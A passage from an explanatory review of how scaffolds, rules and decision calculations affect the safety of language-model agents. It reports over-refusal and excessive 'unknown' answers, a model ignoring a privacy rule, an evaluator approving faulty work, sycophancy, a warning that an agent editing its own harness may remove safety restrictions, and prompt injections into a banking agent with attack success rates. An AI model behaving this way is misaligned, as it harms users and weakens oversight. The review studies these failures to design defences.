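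*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates forming a belief from acting on it, and finds that training a model to do one better doesn't necessarily improve the other. Wording may matter as well, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets out a useful test of this that expresses the same preference in several ways. Acting when the probability exceeds 33 percent, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet at two to one should all lead to the same decisions.

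These findings favour a design in which the language model estimates the probability, the designer assigns a value to each outcome, and program code compares the options. The agent's shifting preferences then can't affect the result, and a rough estimate will often do because the probability only has to be on the right side of a threshold. Yamin and colleagues didn't test this design. An error in the probability can still lead to the wrong choice, for example when an agent overlooks a login code and so reports a low probability.

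### A minimum set by policy

A fixed rule can protect the user from some of those errors. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) raises the concern that a model may recognise a risk and still not request the human approval that company policy requires. This causes no visible failure, so people may not notice it until an audit.

Their system, Governed APA, handles new employees at a company that runs contact centres. For each person, a language model chooses one of three levels of checking: standard, enhanced or human approval. The decision passes through four stages:

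1. Program code checks that the employee's record is complete and in the right format.
2. The model chooses one of the three levels and must give a reason.
3. Code works out the minimum level that policy allows and raises the model's choice if it is too low.
4. If the model's answer is invalid, code ignores it and applies the policy directly.

For a valid answer, the rule in stage 3 is:

final level = the stricter of (the model's choice, the policy minimum)

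The policy minimum depends on only three facts. A person with access to highly sensitive data needs human approval if they are a manager, an executive or a contractor. Anyone else with that access needs enhanced checks, as does any contractor without it. The model can be stricter than the policy but never more lenient.

Pacella and colleagues tested the system on 166 invented employee records that the company considered realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of them. They used two small models, each with and without the minimum.

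| Model | Required approvals requested | Unnecessary approvals requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 gave all 43 people enhanced checks, one level too low. Its overall accuracy on whether a case needed approval was still 74 percent, because most cases didn't need it. Llama 3.1 made the opposite mistake, which the minimum can't correct because it only raises the level. The drop from 10 unnecessary approvals to eight must come from variation between runs.

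The perfect scores with the minimum follow from its design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on the failure of Qwen2.5 alone, which is hard to interpret because the model hadn't seen the policy. It had only the employee's record and the names of the three levels, and "enhanced" is a reasonable guess for a contractor with access to sensitive data. The experiment shows that a model won't reliably guess a rule it hasn't seen. The researchers would have to put the policy in the prompt to find out whether the model would ignore it. GPT-4o's failure on the phone task is still stronger evidence that a model can ignore a rule it has been given, because its prompt told it not to share sensitive information without consent.

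The language model also added very little to this decision. In one typical run, code raised 143 of Qwen2.5's 166 choices, and a program that applied the policy without any model would have got every approval right. Pacella and colleagues reply that the model is meant for choices that policy doesn't settle, such as which job profile a new employee should have. Enforcing the minimum adds almost no processing time because it needs no extra model calls. Each record took about a minute to process, nearly all of it spent generating text.

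A phone agent could use the same design, with its actions ordered from forwarding to asking to refusing. A rule might set asking as the minimum whenever the message contains a six-digit number and the recipient isn't in the user's contacts. The agent could still refuse, but it couldn't forward the message without asking, even if it was confident the number was harmless. The rule would miss a message that describes the code in words, such as "the code is the year I was born, twice".

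Pacella and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on correct records and a correct policy. It doesn't cover facts that a model extracts from free text, or instructions that an attacker hides there. A phone agent often has no data as well structured as an office's employee records, which have a field for "contractor". If its designer needs a language model to decide whether a message contains a secret, the rule is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

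### Requiring evidence that an action will help

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) combines a calculation with a strict rule. Before an agent changes something, such as a database or a server, a program has to establish from past data that the change will help. This is difficult when something else influences both the action and the outcome, which is called confounding. For example, if engineers usually restart servers at night, when few people are using them, restarted servers may look faster in the logs even if restarting does nothing.

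The program, CIVeX, uses a causal graph that someone has approved in advance. It checks whether the graph allows it to separate the action's effect from those of other causes, then gives one of four verdicts:

- **Execute:** the data can establish the effect, and even a cautious estimate shows a benefit.
- **Reject:** the data can establish the effect, but a cautious estimate doesn't show a benefit, or the action costs too much.
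- **Experiment:** the data can't establish the effect, but the action is cheap and reversible, so the agent can try it at random and collect better data.
- **Abstain:** the data can't establish the effect, and the action is too costly or irreversible to try.

In one example, an agent wants to add an index to a database to speed up searches. The graph shows that the numbers of searches and updates affect both the decision to add an index and the speed. After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The bound is above zero and the cost is within the limit, so the agent can go ahead. If the graph also included a hidden common cause, no adjustment would be enough and CIVeX would request an experiment. If the graph is correct and the statistics are valid, the chance of approving a harmful action is at most 5 percent.

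Rovai compared CIVeX with Claude models on 1,890 simulated cases. The models received the same graph as CIVeX and a summary of the same data. In the misleading cases, a strong hidden cause made helpful actions look harmful and vice versa. The score rewarded helpful actions and correct refusals.

| Method | Harmful actions, ordinary cases | Score, ordinary cases | Harmful actions, misleading cases | Score, misleading cases |
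|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | 0.0% | 2.29 | 0.0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning first | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0.0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% | 1.87 | 10.2% | 1.57 |
| Simple gate that trusts the logs | 0.0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Refusing everything | 0.0% | 1.43 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

In the ordinary cases, the simple gate made no mistakes, so CIVeX's causal detail didn't help and its caution only made it miss good opportunities. That detail was essential in the misleading cases. A designer would have to know which kind of case to expect, or accept a lower score on ordinary cases in exchange for protection in misleading ones.

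When Opus reasoned first, it was as safe as CIVeX in the misleading cases but abstained from many actions that CIVeX tested by experiment. Its prompt included an instruction to abstain when in doubt and a warning of heavy penalties for harmful actions, which may partly explain its caution. A prompt that encouraged experiments might have narrowed the gap.

In an ablation of CIVeX, Rovai replaced every experiment with a refusal. The score fell only from 2.29 to 2.04 in ordinary cases, but from 2.23 to 0.99 in misleading ones, the same as refusing everything. The graph showed that the logs were unreliable, but the whole gain in the misleading cases came from the new data that the experiments provided. The simulation supplied those data as a perfect randomised trial, which a real agent would have to carry out itself.

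The method also depends on a correct graph. Rovai tested one kind of error by marking some of the known causes as hidden, and CIVeX still approved no harmful actions. But this error makes the program more cautious. Rovai didn't test the more dangerous error of leaving a real hidden cause out of the graph, which would make the program rely on misleading logs.

The results on other data are mixed. On 7,470 partly simulated decisions about a programme for infants, CIVeX approved 10 harmful actions, while approving everything would have let 487 through. Rovai reports that CIVeX approved no harmful actions on real data from a Japanese online shop, but the published percentages imply that it avoided them by approving nothing, because its accuracy of 56.2 percent equals the share of items it should have rejected.

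### Choosing between calculation and rules

The message model can show how each approach fails. As before, 15 of every 100 messages come from automated senders. Nine of those contain a secret, as does one of the other 85. An agent with a fixed rule asks about every automated message and forwards the rest. A calculating agent estimates the chance of a secret and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A combined agent does the same calculation but must at least ask about every automated message. The table gives the average utility per message.

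| Situation | Rule only | Calculation only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, and a leak does damage of 90 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| The agent puts every message's chance of a secret at 2% | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| The agent puts every message's chance of a secret at 30% | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Accurate estimates, but a leak does damage of 990 | −1.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In the first row, the rule and the calculation lead to exactly the same actions, so working out probabilities for each message would be wasted effort. The rule still depends on modelling, because before the agent ran, its designer had to discover that automated messages are the risky ones.

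The second row shows the main danger of calculating. An estimate of 2 percent is just below the threshold for asking, so the agent forwards everything, including the nine login codes from banks. The rule doesn't use the estimate, so it isn't affected. The rule fails in the last row because the stakes have changed, perhaps after the user started a job that involves confidential information. The calculating agent starts asking about every message as soon as someone updates the figure for damage, while the rule continues to forward 85 of every 100 messages until someone rewrites it.

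The combined agent avoids both large losses but still has the small one in the third row, where it asks too often. Governed APA had the same weakness with Llama 3.1. This tradeoff makes sense when a leak is much worse than an interruption, but not when the two are about equally bad. A designer could cap the agent's caution for clearly harmless messages, which Pacella and colleagues suggest as future work, but a mistake in that rule could cause a leak.

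A rule is the better choice when code can identify the dangerous cases by checking a few facts, and when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. For example, a rule that blocks bank transfers above a set amount only has to check the amount, without forecasting what the transfer would lead to. A calculation is more useful when the right action depends on several facts that vary from case to case, such as who will receive a message and how urgently they need it. No list of rules will cover every combination of such facts, but a calculation only works if the agent's estimates are good enough to tell the cases apart.

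None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same agent tasks. Chen and colleagues and Marom measured the quality of choices such as which stock to buy, while Pacella and colleagues counted missed approvals. A fair test would give one agent a set of dangerous and harmless tasks and run it with a fixed minimum, with a calculated value, and with both. Some of the dangers should be new to whoever wrote the rules, since a rule will do well on the cases it was written for.

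## Experiments that add or remove structure

To see what a scaffold changes, Gringras gave six models the same questions with and without one. The models, all in their February 2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The 2,617 questions came from four sets of safety tests:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. In some questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of guessing from a stereotype.
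- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming.
- A sycophancy test (500) presents a person with a stated opinion and checks whether the model simply agrees.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. The critic scaffold calls the same model a second time to check the answer for unsafe, biased or false statements, and the model may then revise its answer once. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends each part to a separate "worker" call, and combines the results in a final call. Gringras excluded some answers, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

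| Safe answers | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

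Some large changes don't show up in the overall score. On BBQ, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 percent when the passage left the answer open, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 percent when the passage gave the answer. A phone agent with the same fault would keep asking the user about plainly harmless messages.

Map-reduce also had mixed effects on refusals. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37 percent of harmless requests, down from 57 percent, but Llama 4 refused 83 percent of harmful requests, down from 94 percent.

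### How the answer options got lost

Three of the four tests are multiple-choice. Gringras traced the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in half of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. The final call received the full question again, but it had to choose an option using partial answers from workers, most of which had not received the options.

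Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA both with and without this change.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
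| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60 percent. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers while Llama 4 recovered none, so the missing options can't explain the whole loss. The added instruction may also have helped.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain why map-reduce lowers accuracy. When Gringras prompted for extended reasoning but kept the question whole, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, a map-reduce chain from the LangChain toolkit, whose workers could see the original question, lost 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version.

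A safety scaffold could lose information in a similar way. Suppose one call checks the text of a message and another checks the recipient. The first may approve a login code because it could be going to the user's own tablet, and the second may approve an unfamiliar number because the message could be a recipe. Unless some call receives both facts, the agent may send the code to a stranger.

### Four levels of intensity

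Gringras's second experiment comes closest to testing the effect of different amounts of structure. All six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions under four conditions, giving 14,400 evaluations. In one condition, the model answered directly. The other three used the same chain of four calls, but with increasingly forceful instructions to look for bias (on BBQ) or misconceptions (on TruthfulQA).

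| Average accuracy of the six models | Direct | Minimal | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 92.4% | 91.9% | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 85.7% | 85.8% | 88.4% | 93.1% |

Replacing direct answers with the minimal chain added calls but hardly changed the averages. More forceful instructions, with no extra calls, raised one average and lowered the other considerably. For most models, then, the wording of the checks mattered more than the number of calls. Llama 4 was an exception on TruthfulQA, where the minimal chain alone raised its accuracy from 69 to 79 percent.

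On BBQ, the aggressive instructions made the models too reluctant to answer. When the passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. Mistral's overall accuracy on BBQ fell by 22 points and Opus's by only 2.3.

None of the four levels added variables, probabilities or causal arrows, so designers can't use the experiment to decide how large a risk diagram should be. Gringras also presents these results as descriptive, without the statistical tests planned in advance.

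### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, so a designer who saw only the average would miss its large and opposite effects on two of the models. The share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the person's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0 percent when it answered directly to 32.2 percent with map-reduce. Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 percent.

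The way each model split the questions may explain part of this. When sub-questions repeated the person's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent otherwise. Opus repeated such details in half of its questions and Llama 4 in a quarter. But DeepSeek repeated them most often, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. Gringras found the pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

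### Question formats, scoring and real actions

Changing the format of a question can affect the score as much as adding a scaffold. When Gringras removed the answer options and let five of the models reply freely, the sycophancy score rose from 34 to 53 percent and the BBQ score from 94 to 99 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free replies, so these differences reflect the change in scoring as well as the change in format.

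The scoring method can also create false findings. Gringras reports that searching replies for typical refusal phrases, instead of having a language model judge them, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *Regret Dominates Surprise* measured its refusal rates with this kind of search.

All four tests measure answers to questions, so they don't show whether an agent would leak a password or delete a file. Even the ReAct scaffold had no outside tools, and it used its simple tools in only about a quarter of its runs. Results might be very different for an agent that reads web pages and acts on what it finds.

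Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduces the loss caused by map-reduce to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that model.

The three scaffolds were also standard designs that nobody had optimised for safety. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies scaffolds and keeps the more successful ones. When the search rewarded both safety and task performance, the scaffolds it found improved safety benchmark scores by 79.4 percent on average, without reducing capability. Rosser and Foerster also ran a search that rewarded scaffolds for getting around the model's safety training while still doing well on tasks.

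Adding structure can greatly improve safety if someone selects it for that purpose. But a search for high scores may find a scaffold that suits the benchmark and little else, so designers should test the winning scaffold on new kinds of danger. Candidate scaffolds can also differ in many ways, so an overall gain doesn't show how much structure was needed.

### Is wrong structure worse than none?

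Hahm and colleagues never gave their agent an incorrect causal diagram, but Xu and Fu did something similar with reasoning questions in *NoisyCausal*. Each question is based on a known causal graph of three to seven variables. It describes a situation, such as an infection, a medicine and a recovery, and may include irrelevant or misleading details.

| Graph given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
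| Correct graph, with the full prompt | 80.7% |
| Correct graph, as a bare list of arrows | 74.3% |
| No graph | 65.3% |
| Variable names shuffled | 63.4% |
| Arrows randomly rewired | 60.9% |

On these questions, the randomly rewired graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with no graph, while the correct graph raised it by 15.4. Supplying graphs would therefore improve average accuracy if more than about 22 percent of them were correct and the rest were randomly rewired.

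An agent may need its graphs to be right much more often than that, because one missed leak can do more damage than several correct decisions can offset. A language model's own mistakes are also unlikely to be random. For example, if it leaves out the arrow from "unfamiliar recipient" to "privacy violation", the rest of the diagram may still look sensible, so the agent will have less reason to doubt it.

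*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to work out the structure itself. Five small open models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) answered yes-or-no questions about the effects of interventions, such as whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers with no readable yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Four steps of causal reasoning | 30.9% | 48.1% |
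| Structured form to fill in | 57.2% | 3.4% |

The step-by-step prompt did badly largely because the models often failed to give a usable answer. Among usable answers, accuracy was around 60 percent, close to that of direct answers. The form asked the models to list the causal arrows, write down the intervention and answer in a fixed format. The form solved most of the format problem, but accuracy was still 5.4 points lower than with no structure.

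The average again combines gains and losses. The form raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, and lowered it by 10 to 13 points for the other three models. We can't tell from these scores whether the models drew the wrong graph or misused the right one. Yu and Zhou tested larger models only with direct prompts, so we don't know whether the form would help those models.

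They also replaced familiar words such as "smoking" with symbols such as X₁, keeping the causal structure the same. Accuracy on direct answers fell by 7 points, which suggests that the models relied partly on their existing associations with the words. A safety scaffold could have the same weakness if it recognised the danger in "password" but not in an unusual name for the same thing.

The effect of structure also depends on the task when an agent can run its own experiments. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simulated machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The agents had to work out which objects mattered and what the rule was. In the main test, the rule changed without warning after a set number of successes.

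One version of the agent received only a description of the task. A second also had a fixed graph of four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence and verify the answer. A third added monitors that could detect a surprise and insert a new stage. With an easy new rule, the first version was correct in 87 percent of runs, the second in 77 percent and the third in 89 percent.

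The agent did worse with the fixed graph alone than the plain agent did, but the difference could be due to chance. With the graph, the agent more often triggered the rule change on its last test, so it answered without seeing the new rule in action. On a harder rule, though, the graph accounted for 94 percent of the improvement in accuracy in runs where the agent had seen the machine work under the new rule.

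The full scaffold gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only 70 percent of the time, even though Alderete and colleagues had included monitors for both possibilities. The full scaffold also cost 30 to 50 percent more than the plain agent.

### Removing parts as models improve

Even a scaffold that suits one model may be unnecessary for its successor, because scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and those assumptions go out of date. Developers often call the software around an agent a "harness", and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats deciding what to remove as part of designing one.

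In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a harness for building complete applications that omitted a feature of an earlier harness. The earlier one cleared the agent's context between sessions and gave a summary to a fresh agent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer left these resets out of the new harness from the start.

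To simplify the new harness, the engineer first cut it back drastically, but couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had been important. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time and checked the effect:

- **Sprints** divided the work into one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without them.
- **The planner** turned a short request into a full specification. It stayed, because without it the agent built simpler applications.
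- **The evaluator** tried out the finished application and reported faults. With Opus 4.5 it was useful throughout the work. With Opus 4.6 it was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

This is a developer's account of a few projects, in which the developer judged the applications mostly by using them. The early runs are relevant to any safety scaffold that uses a second model as a checker. In those runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Its judgements seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

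In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) more systematically measured the effect of removing parts. They switched off each part of a harness in turn, ranked the parts by their effects on task scores and computing cost, and then removed more and more of them. They tested the smaller harnesses on new tasks. All the agents ran on the same open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, completed 29.4 percent of a set of research-style questions with all 27 removable parts, 35.0 percent with only three of them, and 14.4 percent with none. These percentages match 53, 63 and 26 successes in 180 runs, so the gain from removing 24 parts could be due to chance, but the drop from removing the last three is too large for that. Another harness, PaperQA2, did best with all its parts. Removing parts sometimes raised the cost, for instance when an agent no longer recognised that it had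 finished.

In two other studies, removing any group of components from a harness lowered its score. *Harness^2* (2026) tested an automatically improved harness that scored 80.8, compared with 72.4 for the original. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), the removals lowered the score from 83.1 to between 73.4 and 79.5. Both systems had recently adapted their components to the kind of task being tested, which may explain why they had fewer unnecessary components than OpenHands.

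Harnesses still differ in quality when the model is stronger. With GPT-5.4, the design found by *HarnessFlow* (2026) scored 1.9 and 2.7 points higher than two rival harnesses. These margins don't show how much the model needed a harness.

Testing parts one at a time can mislead a designer when the parts interact. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a harness with a ledger and a file of lessons. For a model with 9 billion parameters, neither helped alone, but together they clearly raised the score. A designer adding parts one at a time would have rejected both, just as the greedy loop can reject two refinements that help only together. Removing parts one at a time can also make backups look unnecessary. If two checks catch the same login codes, removing either one changes nothing, so a designer might conclude that neither is needed and leave the user unprotected by removing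 both.

The same study found that the smaller of two small models still needed a check before finishing, but the larger did not. On new tasks, the smaller model delivered a result 88 percent of the time with the check and 73 percent without it.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while parts that separate roles or control what each agent sees don't obviously depend on the model's strength. By this reasoning, a list of typical privacy harms might become unnecessary once a model reliably identifies those harms without it. A rule that stops the agent from sending money without approval could still be useful, because a capable model can misread a request or follow an attacker's instructions.

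These removal studies measured how well agents completed tasks, not how much harm they avoided, which is the main problem with applying them to safety. In the message model, forwarding a harmless message is worth 10 and asking the user first is worth 8. If none of the test messages contained a secret, a designer who kept whatever scored highest would remove the step of asking.

An automated search could make the same mistake faster. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit its own harness may remove safety restrictions, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the part the agent can edit.

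Before removing a safety check, a designer should test the new model with and without it on dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones. This can take many tasks, because even if the agent handled 300 independent dangerous tasks without the check and never failed, the designer could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1 percent.

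## Modelling once in advance or afresh at each decision

Phillips's board had a single design to approve, and the £80 million at stake easily justified a week of modelling. A phone agent may handle thousands of messages a year, each worth a few units of utility, so it can't model every one at length. But its designers can do some of the modelling before the agent runs, and the agent can then use the result in every later decision.

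### Spreading the cost over many messages

In the earlier example, further work could move the estimate of *p*, the chance that a message contains a secret, to anywhere between 0 and 0.04. Refining the estimate was worth about 0.36 units per message. If the work uses 0.5 units each time, the agent loses 0.14 units per message and should act without it. If the designers can instead do the work once for 500 units, the total benefit exceeds that amount after about 1,400 messages.

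The second calculation holds only if the study settles something that the messages have in common. Suppose the designers know only that between 0 and 4 percent of messages contain secrets. One study can settle the true rate for every message. But there is a 56 percent chance that the rate is below the threshold for asking the user, in which case the agent keeps forwarding messages and the study gains nothing. If the rate turns out to be 4 percent, asking gains 1.6 per message, which makes up for the study after about 310 messages.

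Now suppose the designers already know that the average is 2 percent, but the probability varies with each message's contents. Another study of the average would be worthless, and only inspecting each message would help. But each inspection uses up 0.5, which is more than it gains.

Many useful details have one part that applies to all messages and another that is specific to each. The link between automated senders and secrets is shared, but the agent still has to look up who sent a particular message. Each lookup gains 0.8 units and uses 0.1, a net gain of 0.7, so a 500-unit study that discovered the link would recover those units after about 710 messages, provided the facts didn't change first. If banks stopped texting login codes after 500 messages, the designers would have recovered only 350 units.

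### Turning a decision model into a table or a tree

Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (2013), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, first published in 1989, analyse this choice formally. To compile a decision model is to work out the best action for each situation in advance and store the answers. The alternative is to calculate the best action whenever a case arises. They compare the two by net value over the system's lifetime:

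net value = r × (value of the recommendations − cost of delay) − cost of memory

The bracket covers a single case, and *r* converts it to a total for all the cases the system will ever handle. The formula leaves out the cost of building the model, so a designer would also have to subtract that cost, such as the 500 units for the study.

Their basic model has one uncertain fact, one yes-or-no action and a set of yes-or-no clues that are independent once the fact is known. Each clue multiplies the odds. In the message example, the odds of a secret start at 1 to 9. An automated sender multiplies them by 13.5 and any other sender by about 0.107, giving probabilities of 0.6 and 0.012, as before. A compiled rule stores only the resulting actions, which are to ask about automated messages and forward the rest.

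A table that covers every combination of *n* clues needs 2ⁿ entries, so Heckerman and his co-authors choose the clues with a greedy loop like the one Poh and Horvitz later used for refinements. With strong clues, a table using about 16 of them lost less than 1 percent of the value of using them all. A 16-clue table has 65,536 entries and fits in 8 kilobytes. With weak clues, keeping the loss that small took about 50 clues, and a table that size would fill roughly 140 terabytes. These figures come from invented distributions of clue strength, but they suggest that ready-made rules suit problems in which a few facts settle most cases.

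A tree can save space by using a clue only where it matters. For example, the agent might ask the user about any message from an automated sender. For other senders, it would check for a six-digit number and forward the message if there was none. If there was one, it would check whether the recipient was in the user's contacts. This tree has four endings, whereas a full table of the three clues has eight entries.

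Lehner and Sadigh (*Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams*, 2013, first published in 1993) build such trees for teams of people who have to act quickly. They attach a default decision to every question, so someone who runs out of time can stop anywhere and take the default. The procedure adds the question with the largest gain, after multiplying each gain by the probability of reaching that point in the tree. Lehner and Sadigh acknowledge that the method doesn't handle problems such as failed sensors, or changing situations in which a piece of information may become more or less valuable.

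### Improving a policy while counting the cost

A designer also has to decide how far to refine the rules. *An Anytime Algorithm for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, by Horsch and Poole, describes a method that starts with a policy that ignores all the available information, then refines it one branch at a time. A phone agent's first policy might be to ask about every message. The next version might distinguish automated senders from others, and a later one might check the recipient on one branch only. Each version is a usable policy, so the designer can stop at any point.

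Horsch and Poole tested the method on a simulated agent with ten moves to reach a goal in a maze. The agent could detect nearby walls but not its own position, and by the tenth move it had 49 earlier actions and sensor readings to draw on. They estimated that working through every combination would take about 23 billion years on their computer. Their method took 73 minutes on average to make twenty refinements. In one maze, the resulting policy guided an agent with perfect sensors and movement to the goal from 20 of the 23 starting positions. Across four mazes, the policies for such an agent fell 9 to 30 percent short of the best possible value.

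In a follow-up, Horsch and Poole, in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, subtract the cost of computing from the value of the policy. To decide when to stop, they estimate what the next step will gain:

estimated gain = (predicted value of the best policy − value of the current policy) ÷ number of branches left to refine

Nobody knows the value of the best policy in advance, so the researchers predicted it from 100 small, randomly generated problems that they could solve completely, and separately from smaller mazes. In their example, which assumes a penalty for modelling that rises ever faster, the best time to stop was after three refinements. They would have stopped after about 10 using the prediction from random problems, and after six using the one from smaller mazes. Predicting from similar problems gave a closer estimate, but both predictions would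 have led to too much modelling.

When to stop refining a model also depends on whether a designer does the work once in advance or an agent repeats it for every message. A refinement that takes 5 units of effort and gains 0.01 units per message is a waste for the agent, but it gains 100 units for a designer whose rules will cover 10,000 messages.

### Ready-made rules for language model agents

Developers now use language models to do the compiling. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to translate a company's written policy into rules, which ordinary code then enforces. Translating an airline's customer service policy took 40 model calls. The code enforces the rules without calling a model and takes a few millionths of a second per decision.

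Yu and his co-authors compared these rules with a checker, a language model that read the conversation and judged each action that would change something, such as a booking. Over 250 simulated conversations, the checker made 347 calls and added 74 percent to the running time. The agent completed 47.6 percent of tasks with the rules and 47.2 percent with the checker. Counting all calls equally, the checker matches the 40 calls used for the rules after about 29 conversations. The researchers built the checker themselves from a published description, so its original developers might have got better results from it.

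Working in advance also leaves time for more careful checks. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a computer checks proofs about a policy when developers build it, so the agent never waits for a proof. *QuadSentinel* (2025) uses a language model to translate the policy before the agent runs, when there is no time limit and experts can correct the translation.

They may well need to, because a mistake in a compiled rule repeats at every decision. When Yu and colleagues switched off their compiler's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. A retail instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else became a rule that also blocked the tools for identifying customers. Other errors show up only in use. One telecoms policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills.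 Replaying old conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well.

Deriving a new policy for each task doesn't necessarily give better protection. In simulated banking tasks, attackers who hid instructions in the agent's reading material succeeded 46.5 percent of the time with no defence, 5.6 percent of the time against Progent, which uses a language model to write a policy for each request, and never against the compiled rules. Most of Progent's failures involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the account, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict where the money went. The bank's general policy allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, which prevented these attacks. But it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared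 only in the bill itself.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

All these calculations weight each situation by how often it is expected to occur, and an attacker can change those frequencies. Suppose a model treats messages from ordinary phone numbers as safe because only 1 percent of them contain a secret. Forwarding one is worth 9 on average and asking 7.9, so the compiled rule is to forward. Attackers then find a service that sends login codes from ordinary numbers, and half of the messages they get the agent to forward contain a code. For those messages, forwarding is worth −40 on average and asking 3.

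If attackers send more than about 2.5 percent of the messages in the "safe" group, asking about the whole group becomes the better rule. They can keep using the same trick until someone changes the existing rule. Old logs won't show the problem because they predate the attack.

Lehner and Sadigh's procedure has the same weakness. If a question would gain 40 units in a situation that arises once in 100,000 messages, its weighted gain is 0.0004 units, and the designer will probably leave the question out. That is sensible when the situation arises by chance, but an attacker who discovers the gap can make it arise every day.

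A designer can reduce this danger by basing rules on facts that an attacker can't easily control. For the nine attack goals in the banking tests, Yu and colleagues' rules had to check only three things: whether the recipient was known, who had supplied a password, and whether the user had asked for a change. Rewording the hidden instructions doesn't change these facts. The code also takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the user approved.

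In 11 of 140 tests with Llama 3.3 as the agent, injected instructions still led to payments to people the user had paid before. The payments totalled $41,250, including $40,000 sent during a task in which the user had only asked a question. None of the money reached the attacker's account, but a real attacker might first get onto the list of past recipients, perhaps by selling the user something cheap.

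### Dividing the work

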